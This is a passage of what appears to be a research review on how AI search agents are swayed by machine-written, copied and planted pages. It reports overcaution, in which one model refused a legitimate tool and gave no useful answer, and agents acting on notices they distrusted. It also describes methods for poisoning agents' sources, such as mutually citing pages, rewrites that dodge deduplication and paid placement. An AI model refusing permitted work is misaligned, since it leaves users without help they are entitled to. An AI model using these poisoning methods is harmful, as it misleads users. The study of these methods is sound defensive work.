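| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them too, but for products they didn't. However, the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item, so the smaller differences for papers and films are uncertain. GPT-4 also wrote its film summaries from just the title and year, so its summaries and the human-written ones may have contained different facts.

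Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these results to find out whether each model favoured its own writing. The analysis splits the share of choices that went to a model's text into four parts:

share = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + own-text bonus

The bonus for a model judging its own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the data show no clear preference for a model's own writing. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. A seller may therefore need only one model-written description to appeal to agents that use different companies' models. Żatuchin runs a business that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this interest, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data.

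In the typical test for which Żatuchin had the necessary data, the order of the options alone decided 40% of the choices. Showing each pair in both orders turns those choices into ties, which pulls the overall share towards 50% and can make a preference look weaker than it is.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the models' tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded one passage at a time on whether it answered a query, so a rewrite with the same facts should get the same grade. The models in the product test had to choose between two descriptions of an identical product, which differed in little except their writing and order. A slight preference for one style can strongly skew the results when the options are otherwise alike, but have no effect when their facts differ.

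A 2025 study that Żatuchin reviews fits this account. Models favoured their own text when the prompt was about style, but not when they had to answer factual questions from retrieved passages. An agent looking for the number of road deaths should therefore be less exposed to the bias than one asked which insurer to choose. The bias could favour the insurer's boast about its customers, but probably not its summary of the ministry's table.

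The differences among search tools come from the training data in dense retrieval and from the query's wording in word matching, so an agent's builder can't assume that a result for one tool applies to another.

All these experiments also used older models to write or judge the text. The retrieval studies mainly used the Llama family, and the product test used models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the bias in current systems is unknown.

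### Filling the search results with machine-written pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens to search results and answers as machine-written pages become more common. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and downloaded ten Google results for each. Then they had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, write two sets of new documents:

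- For the search-optimised set, the model played a search marketing specialist. It combined a random selection of the ten Google results into one article and worked in distinctive keywords from them.
- For the misleading set, the model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the Google results. It then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

In each of 20 rounds, the researchers added one machine-written document per question, which raised the machine-written share of the pool from 0% to 67%. In each round, either BM25 or a language model chose the top ten documents, and GPT-5-nano used them to answer the question.

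| Documents added | Share of pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, model ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| Search-optimised | 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Search-optimised | 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Search-optimised | 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | 33% | 14% | 0.02% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
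| Misleading | 50% | 24% | 0.01% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Misleading | 67% | 19% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 67.9% |

Search-optimised documents were overrepresented in the top ten results at every stage. When they made up 67% of the pool, they received 87% of the answers' citations with BM25 and 82% with the model ranker. But accuracy hardly changed, and with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move each figure by one or two percentage points.

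This result is weak evidence of source bias, because the new documents were better in some ways than the ones they displaced. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged 67% of the search-optimised documents correct, compared with 52% of the Google results. The optimised documents also contained keywords chosen to help them rank, and each drew on several pages. A ranker that ignored authorship might still have put them first. Yu and colleagues also don't report checking that people wrote the original Google results, so the machine-written share may have been higher than the table shows.

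The misleading documents did much worse. With BM25, they made up 19% to 24% of the top ten once they were at least half the pool, while the model ranker kept out nearly all of them. Even when BM25 put them in the top ten, the model that wrote the answers gave them at most 0.5% of its citations. Accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

An agent shouldn't expect the same protection on every subject. MS MARCO is a public dataset from 2016, so the models may have already known many of the answers and rejected documents that contradicted them. A model can't know last year's number of road deaths from training if the ministry published it after the model was trained. The misleading articles were also crude clickbait, which is an easier test than a sober page with one wrong figure would be. Yu and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't cover expert attempts to manipulate rankings.

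### Reading articles based on the model's own answers

A different kind of loop arises when someone asks a model a question, publishes the answer as an article, and the model later finds that article while answering the same question. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*. Both work at Graphite, the marketing firm whose estimates of machine-written citations appear above.

They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. As in Graphite's study of ChatGPT's citations, most questions asked for a comparison and the rest were open requests for advice. In every round a model answered the question ten times from its sources. It then expanded one or more of those answers into articles, with instructions not to change the answer, and the articles joined the sources for the next round. There were three versions of the simulation:

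| Simulation | What happens to the sources | Rounds | Comparison questions that collapsed | Open questions that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source in each round | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original source in each round | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One article joins a pool in each round, and a search picks ten passages | 30 | 77% | 75% |

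These figures are for GPT-5.2 Chat. Druck and Smith count a comparison question as collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same items, and an open question as collapsed if every pair of answers they sample says essentially the same thing. Before the model read any of its own articles, 2% to 3% of comparison questions and 21% to 32% of open questions already counted as collapsed. Of all 1,528 runs, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. Control runs without the new articles did not collapse.

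In Replace One, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed after one article replaced one of the five to ten sources. Replacing every source at once raised the figure only to 29%.

Druck and Smith ran a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch nine times. Different names survived each time, so the answers did not converge on a best one. Even names that appeared in all ten original answers had a 7% to 10% chance of disappearing by the end of a run. Random variation in the first few rounds could therefore determine which names every later answer included.

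Druck and Smith compared how often the model cited different kinds of source to see why one article mattered so much. It cited 39% of the articles based on its own answers, 9% of the original sources that a detector labelled AI-generated or mixed, and 7% of the human-written ones. Some of the difference reflects quality, because the articles based on the model's answers addressed the question more directly. But among sources that GPT-5.2 gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited 38% of the articles based on its own answers and 13% of the originals. In a regression that included eight quality scores, being based on the model's own answer raised a source's chance of citation by 26 percentage points, while being AI-generated without that link made no significant difference.

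This result is compatible with Żatuchin's finding that models don't clearly favour their own writing if models favour text that agrees with the answer they would have given anyway. In the product test, every description covered the same item, so a model's own text differed from the others mainly in style. In the collapse simulations, the model's own article also contained its own answer. Żatuchin finds a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models favoured passages they had written, and those passages also restated what the models already believed. Druck and Smith say their data can't separate the effect of content from that of style.

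The simulations exaggerate how quickly this would happen on the web. Each article was an expanded answer to the same question the model would be asked again, and in two of the three versions the model always received that article. No new human-written pages appeared in any round, whereas on the web reviewers would keep visiting restaurants and ministries would keep publishing figures. Commercial systems may also remove near-duplicates or otherwise keep their sources varied.

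Druck and Smith also left out questions with one correct answer, because answers to those should be identical. Their results therefore have little bearing on the number of road deaths. They are more relevant to why deaths fell, where several explanations may be partly true and an agent could drop one because an earlier answer happened to omit it.

### How stable accuracy can hide a loss of evidence

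Yu and colleagues use the term "deceptively healthy" for the state in which machine-written pages fill the results but answers stay accurate. All their search-optimised articles were based on the same ten Google results, so when these articles filled eight of the top ten places, the agent had more pages that agreed but no new information about the world. Such agreement is weak corroboration, as the earlier calculation of common origins showed.

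Accuracy doesn't reveal this loss, because it measures how many answers are right, not whether the agent can tell which ones. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 68 right. At first, its sources agree on 60 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. An answer is then right 88% of the time (60 of 68) when the sources agree but only 25% of the time (8 of 32) when they disagree, so the agent can use disagreement as a signal to investigate further.

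Now suppose articles derived from one another replace most of the sources, so that the sources agree on all 100 questions. The agent still gets 68 right, but agreement now means only a 68% chance of being right and no longer helps the agent identify the 32 wrong answers. If the agent trusts agreement as much as it did before, it will be overconfident about every answer. These numbers are made up, and neither simulation measured how well agents could spot their own mistakes.

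Asking the model the same question several times wouldn't help. In a collapsed simulation, all ten answers agree because they are based on the same articles, so their agreement is not an independent check on those articles.

Copied evidence is also slow to change. If the ministry corrected its figure from 1,624 to 1,642, every article written from the old table would still give 1,624 until its publisher updated it. In the meantime, an agent that went by the majority would reject the correction. Yu and colleagues used questions with fixed answers, so their accuracy figures couldn't show this problem.

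Druck and Smith suggest filtering out machine-written pages and removing near-duplicates as possible remedies. They add that a single article can start a collapse, so even a filter that misses few pages might not be enough. A filter would also let through an article by a journalist who asked ChatGPT why road deaths had fallen and wrote up the answer in their own words. The agent would be more likely to catch such an article if it checked whether the article had its own evidence, such as an interview or a dataset.

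## Experiments with false pages placed among an agent's sources

The misleading articles that Yu and colleagues added to search results were crude clickbait, and the models rarely cited them. Other researchers got far stronger effects with more plausible planted pages, meaning pages or passages that someone puts among an agent's sources to test or change what it concludes. In one test of research agents, a single false document produced false conclusions in more than half of the reports, even though the underlying models had labelled the same documents misleading when asked to check them. Warnings and verification steps usually helped but rarely solved the problem, and some made models reject accurate information too.

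### How models choose between conflicting sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, then named a source for each table and recorded it again:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

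The researchers used 7,440 such conflicts and showed the models each pair in both orders. The people, places and sources were all fictional, so the models couldn't rely on memory or on a real newspaper's reputation.

The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the earlier finding that a site's popularity influences models.

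This ranking no longer held when the less trusted source's answer appeared twice. The table shows how far the average model moved towards a social media answer that conflicted with a government one.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |

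All the models ended up preferring the social media answer in the first two cases, but kept to the government's in the third. The first and third cases contain the same evidence, two users who agree, while the second contains only one user. So reading the same content twice affected the models' answers much more than the number of people behind it.

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer when a table appeared twice as the original model had answered when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for government sources over unattributed ones also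 fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Removing duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this test, but web pages are harder to deduplicate because a publisher can have a model reword each copy.

### Copies and rewrites

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared identical and reworded news reports. The study gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, and counted how many claims each model accepted.

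| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

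Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that seemed to discount copies, since its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, which one author could easily have written.

The note about the shared source stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the false claims, but that was an overcorrection. Three copies of a report give no more evidence than one, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. The model accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note made it reject the true claims too.

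Software can remove copies before the model reads them, but rewrites are much harder to catch. A standard detector, which compares word sequences in two articles, detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. A second test checks whether an article contains names that an earlier one lacks. It distinguished the models' rewrites well from independent reports of the same event, but it detected only 17% of the real articles that shared a source.

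Metales and colleagues tried a filter on a collection of 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. The filter used both tests to show phi4 only one report from each linked group. Phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the lies without the filter. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting. It accepted 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details, because new details make a copy look like independent reporting.

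### One false document in a research task

Agents could in principle do better than these models, because they can search for more evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested this with MisKnow-Agent, a program that writes documents supporting a chosen false conclusion. They paired each of 100 research tasks with a false conclusion and checked every conclusion against authoritative sources to confirm that it was false. In one task, a chemist asks how to model an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The false documents claim that a certain software setting solves the problem, but the setting doesn't exist.

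The researchers tested seven configurations. Six paired an open-source agent framework (DeerFlow or WebThinker) with one of three models, and the seventh was Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. A model scored the reports, and it agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

None of the open-source configurations' reports reached the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was added. More documents raised the average only slightly, to 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

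The apparent source and style of the documents also mattered. These tests used up to three documents per task, and all the institutions were invented.

| Version of the documents | Six open-source configurations, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper from a prestigious-sounding institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper from a mid-ranking institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper from an obscure source | 46.2% | 8% |
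| Blog post, prestigious-sounding institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, prestigious-sounding institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, prestigious-sounding institution | 37.5% | 28% |

Preferring research papers and established institutions is sensible when they are genuine. A model can easily imitate the format of a paper, so the format alone should count for little. An agent could instead check whether the institution exists and lists the paper.

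The position of the false documents in the search results made almost no difference, with an average of 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they appeared midway, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a false document in its last search has no further searches in which to find contradicting evidence, as it would have had if it found the document early, so a builder might require another check whenever a late result changes the conclusion.

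The share of reports that adopted the false conclusion can be split into two parts:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a false document × share of those where the report adopted its conclusion

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, this came to 94% × 80.9% = 76% for DeerFlow and 72% × 76.4% = 55% for WebThinker. WebThinker did better mainly because it retrieved the false documents less often. Once it had retrieved one, it was nearly as likely as DeerFlow to accept it.

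### Recognising a false document and using it anyway

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check every document, and kept only those that all five labelled misleading. The open-source agents ran on three of these same models and adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports, depending on the configuration.

Because of this selection, the unanimous verdict doesn't show how often models would recognise false pages in general. It does show that the agents' mistakes weren't due to a lack of ability. When checking, the model was asked whether one document's claims were real, whereas when researching it had a question to answer and a document that seemed to answer it.

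Zhu and colleagues tested two defences meant to make the agents check more, using DeerFlow with three models. One was the prompt mentioned earlier, to treat retrieved information as unverified. The other was a second agent that checks the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
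| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro it gave 62%, worse than either alone (57% and 58%). The checking agent may have found the false documents again and taken them as confirmation.

*DRNOISE* (2026) found an even larger effect on questions that an agent must answer by piecing together records. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, but no true document states it. The researchers added one short article that named the wrong supplier. Accuracy over 100 such tasks fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4, and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

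The agents often retrieved true records and still gave the article's answer. They also tended to stop searching sooner, and a simple model in the paper shows how much damage this can do. Suppose disproving the false answer takes m further steps, and the agent has a chance s of stopping before each one. Even if it always answers correctly once it has completed them, its chance of giving the false answer is:

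1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 20% and m = 5, this is 67%. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops before using it. General instructions to verify claims reduced the losses in *DRNOISE* but did not eliminate them.

These tasks are harder than looking up a published figure. An agent can check a false number of road deaths in one step by opening the ministry's table, so with the same s the agent would be wrong only 20% of the time. Finding out why deaths fell is more like the supplier task, since the agent has to combine data on traffic, speed limits and weather. It could stop searching too early if it finds a page with a single confident explanation.

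### Text added to pages that anyone can edit

Someone can also add a false claim to an existing page. Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated restaurant tip appeared earlier, studied pages to which anyone can add text, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open research systems. User-written platforms supplied 17% to 23% of the pages these systems retrieved.

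Every system retrieved the same user-written page for more than one question within a group, and this happened in at least 10 of the 11 groups. One system retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. For commercial systems, the researchers could observe only citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research.

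The researchers intercepted the open systems' search results and added a short promotion for a fictional product or service to one recurring page per topic, which let them measure the effect of an edit without changing any real page. The systems retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 34% to 61% of reports. Between 22% and 37% of reports named the fictional product or service. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models might be less likely to repeat such promotions.

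After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of a medical supplement forum said people were already trying this on their forum, and changed their moderation rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from such forums. One in ten of the resulting reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

Blocking user-written platforms kept the inserted text out, since it appeared nowhere else, but it also weakened the reports. The one system Zhang and colleagues tested this on retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and did not search more to make up for it. An automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they suspect that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses much of what first-hand accounts contribute. Someone asking about road deaths would lose very little, while someone asking how to cancel a broadband contract might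 lose the best evidence available, which is other customers' accounts of what happened to them.

Three filters that look for unusual wording, including the Binoculars detector, were only slightly better than guessing at detecting the promotional text. That text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removed odd-sounding text would have removed ordinary posts instead. The finished reports showed no clear sign of tampering either, since the insertion changed only a small part of each.

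### Endorsing a planted product

Newer models differ greatly in how easily planted pages persuade them to recommend something. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of ten stored Google results with false pages that promoted a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The average depended heavily on the kind of manipulation:

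| What the false pages contained | Recommendations, average of 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% |
| A search snippet that didn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three seemingly separate pages that agree | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

The models almost never obeyed hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, but they often accepted false evidence. The most persuasive pages were the ones that cited one another, even though the citations made their common origin obvious. The second page cited the first, and the third cited both.

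Gemini 3 Flash also recommended the product more often as the number of seemingly separate pages grew, from 39% of cases after one page to 55% after two and 77% after three. Repeating the same page made no clear difference. This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that exact repetition swayed models. The most likely explanation is that they tested older open models, which chose between two fictional facts without reasoning. In the test by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro also largely discounted identical copies but not reworded ones. More capable models may therefore have learned to ignore literal repetition without learning to check whether different pages share an origin. The reliability-weighted retrieval described earlier has the same weakness.

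This study found much lower rates than Zhu and colleagues did, even for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended the planted product in 9.1% of cases, or 31.8% when the pages cited one another, but it adopted 60% to 65% of the false research conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' study. The frameworks and documents differed, so the cause is uncertain. An agent may be less likely to accept claims about an unknown brand than a technical finding in what looks like a research paper.

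A prompt based on standard security guidance told the agent to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims. It lowered the rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

A model can also avoid false recommendations by rejecting too much. Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent. Even with no false pages in the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when the researchers planted pages about a fake add-on, it gave the command to install that add-on every time. Claude would get a perfect score on a test that counts only false recommendations. Its excessive caution may be specific to OpenClaw, since it did not reject legitimate tools in 11 similar questions about other software.

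### Evidence that is hard to disprove

Some false claims come with support that an agent can't easily check, such as an anonymous witness or a leaked report. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, distorted real news articles to make 4,800 false claims. They asked models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, first with no evidence and then with invented evidence. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Across all the models, ratings rose by an average of 93.0%.

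First drafts of the evidence had little effect and sometimes made models more sceptical. Ratings rose after other models revised the drafts to remove conflicts with well-known facts. A single piece of revised evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 85.4%. The evidence also affected models' advice. In 29% of 800 requests, GPT-5 changed its recommendation, often from a cautious one to a riskier one.

The models could not search, so these figures show how persuasive the text was when nothing else was available. An agent that can search could look for the original article. Reasoning alone may not protect it, because the one model tested with and without a reasoning mode generally gave the false claims higher ratings when it reasoned. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on whatever premises they receive.

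Wan and colleagues' remedy is a second model that reads the evidence first and adds a warning about what the evidence seems intended to make the reader believe. The warnings lowered ratings of false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. To check that intent is recognisable, they had GPT-5 classify whether the invented evidence supported or opposed its claim, and it found support in about 99% of cases. But honest evidence supports its claim too, so this check doesn't show that a warning can distinguish deceptive evidence from honest evidence, and the warnings might also lower belief in true claims.

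### Distrusting a notice and acting on it

An agent that correctly marks a page as doubtful may still act on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 false notices, such as payment demands and changes of schedule, each paired with a genuine version. Each model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars. The table shows how often the models did so.

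| Model | False notices, no rating asked | False notices, rating first | False notices it rated 3 or lower | False notices, with forewarning | Genuine notices, no forewarning | Genuine notices, with forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
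| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices that they had rated untrustworthy. Asking for a rating still reduced harmful actions, which were 15 percentage points more common on average without it. Tests that ask for a rating first may therefore make models look safer than they are in normal use.

The model took harmful actions partly because it was obeying the user. When the user just forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion. Making notices look more like scams lowered their credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

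A simple forewarning that some information might be misleading reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, by 8 to 21 points compared with adding unrelated text of the same length. Longer warnings with examples of misinformation worked no better. The forewarning also made Gemini 3.6 Flash act on far fewer genuine notices, down from 89% to 48%.

Training helped more. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims from archives. When asked for a rating first, the trained Llama acted on 27% of the harmful messages, down from 78%, and the trained Gemma 2 9B acted on 16%, down from 87%. Gemma also carried out fewer genuine requests (84%, down from 98%). Without the rating question, the trained Llama still acted on 71% of the harmful messages.

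Some of the false notices, such as those about a changed location, contained nothing that revealed the error, so acting on them was not always unreasonable. It is harder to excuse the models for acting on notices they distrusted. A builder who wants a flag to prevent an action probably has to enforce it outside the model, such as by blocking any payment that depends on a flagged page.

### Which tests used live systems

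None of these experiments published a false page. They differ in how much of a real search system they included:

| Study | How the false material reached the model | Use of live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues; Wan and colleagues | In the prompt | None |
| Metales and colleagues | In the prompt, or inserted into archived news articles | None |
| Kanaan and colleagues | In the conversation, with simulated tools | None |
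| *DRNOISE* | Inserted into a closed collection | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Replaced some stored search results | Live search for follow-up queries outside the stored set |
| Zhang and colleagues | Added to real search results | Live search; commercial agents observed but not tested with false text |
| Zhu and colleagues | Added to search results; supplied to Gemini Deep Research as local sources | Gemini Deep Research, with its own web search on |

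Gemini Deep Research was the only commercial research agent that received false documents, and it received them through a channel meant for a user's own material. It may give more weight to such material than to a page it finds on the web.

Most of these tests also guaranteed, or made very likely, that the false material would reach the model. On the open web, an agent has to find a page first. One of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the fictional product in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. If a page on a new site had only a 1% chance of retrieval, the same system would repeat its claim about once in 200 runs. Tests with posts published on the live web measure retrieval and repetition together.

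## Publishing aimed at agents: field tests and incidents

AI search platforms often cite made-up claims that researchers publish on the live web, at least when nobody else has written about the subject. In a test by researchers at Fudan University, eight of ten platforms cited an invented concept within seven days. Marketers already sell this kind of exposure, and political networks appear to seek it too, although studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat what those networks publish. In the best-documented cases, people used AI to influence what agents read, and hardly any evidence shows agents setting out to manipulate other agents.

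### An invented concept on ten platforms

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) first asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions in English and Chinese. The platforms included ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese services Doubao and DeepSeek. Their answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. The 20 most-cited sites on each platform received from 20.5% (DeepSeek) to 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. On average, about 13 of those 20 sites let ordinary users post, so frequent citation doesn't show that anyone has vetted a page. Some platforms also favoured their owners' sites. Doubao, which belongs to ByteDance, gave ByteDance's sites 25.9% of its citations, 13.5 times their share on the other platforms.

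The researchers then published 27 articles on three subjects: an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an already widely discussed topic. ChatGPT drafted the articles and people edited them. Each contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the researchers could tell when an answer had drawn on it. They questioned all ten platforms every day for a week.

| Subject | Platforms that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers with a distinctive phrase |
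|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 39% | 20% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 5% | 1% |

These percentages are based on the assumption that the 1,004 answers were divided evenly among the subjects. Liu and colleagues give higher ones, such as 62.9% for the concept, because they count each platform only from the day it first cited a post.

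A citation didn't always affect the answer. Thirty-one answers cited a post about the invented product, but only four contained one of the post's distinctive phrases. Such a phrase shows that the answer used the post, but not that it presented the claim as true.

Tests on ten more invented topics, including foods, places and shops, gave similar results overall. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited the posts and 28.8% contained a distinctive phrase. But results varied by topic, with eight platforms citing the posts on one topic and none citing those on another.

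Where a post appeared mattered more than how many posts there were. In five matched pairs of articles about obscure places, the one on a frequently cited site always showed up first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any platform picked one up, and a self-hosted site had no citations a week after the researchers put 40 posts on it. A new site is therefore much less likely to reach an agent than the laboratory tests assumed, though a post on a well-known site may have a good chance.

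The researchers deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days. Some platforms were still citing them four days later, when the measurements ended. An agent that follows such a citation may find no page to check.

The test is most informative about subjects that few or no other pages cover. For the invented concept, the researchers' posts were the only pages available. The much lower rates for the opinion suggest that existing pages reduce the influence of new ones, but the study included only one such subject, and its questions differed from those for the other subjects. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause. They didn't test heavily contested commercial or political questions. A search for last year's road deaths will usually return the ministry's table, and the study doesn't show how often a false post would still affect the answer.

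### The market for citations

Liu and colleagues also bought a generative engine optimisation service. For $14, a vendor published 13 posts about an invented imaging technique on five sites within 28 minutes. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts in an answer that included some of the invented details. This shows that the method can work, but they made only one purchase, so we can't tell how often it does.

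All 13 posts, on five sites, came from one source. The vendor's service includes rewriting a client's material for each site, which makes a shared source harder to spot. The accounts that posted them had previously written about unrelated businesses, so an account's age wouldn't have revealed the campaign. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for abrupt changes of subject, near-duplicate posts and closely spaced publication times, but they haven't measured how well these signs work.

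The same study found 13 companies that advertise such services. Entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese one. Most offer to monitor AI answers and write content for clients, and some also place posts. The companies claim up to 800 clients each, and nobody has verified their results.

Advertising gives publishers another reason to produce cheap pages in bulk. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. The number of sites with low-quality AI-generated content grew more than fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Traffic to them quadrupled, so average traffic per site fell. Their pages requested 184 million adverts in January and 834 million in September. These figures show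 that the business is growing, but they don't measure how many of the pages agents read or cite.

Some publishers appear to build whole sites for models to read. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) describes an audit in which two Perplexity models each named the best products in 380 software categories. Three of the sites the models cited had published a combined 215,128 machine-generated buying guides, and two of those sites title their homepage a "Facts & Grounding Page". Few software shoppers would know the term "grounding", which means fetching documents on which a model can base its answer.

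The three sites probably have one owner, because they share a page template, a domain registrar and a pair of name servers. Two of them ranked the same two products first and second for project estimation software. An agent that read both pages could mistake one publisher's list for agreement between two reviewers.

The three sites received only 181 of the 7,534 citations, or 2.4%. The blog of Guideflow, a company that sells interactive product demos, received 194, more than the research firm Gartner did. Trellner Research found nothing deceptive about this blog, and Guideflow doesn't compete in any of the 380 categories. But its articles are marketing, so an agent should discount any claim in them that helps Guideflow.

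Trellner Research is a little-known publisher, and its audit is small. It tested only Perplexity, running one prompt per category on each model on a single day. Both models returned exactly 3,767 citations, with almost the same mix of popular and obscure sites, so they may well share a search index and not be fully independent tests. The audit didn't check whether the generated guides were accurate. The page counts are easier to trust because they come from lists of pages that the sites publish.

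### The Pravda network

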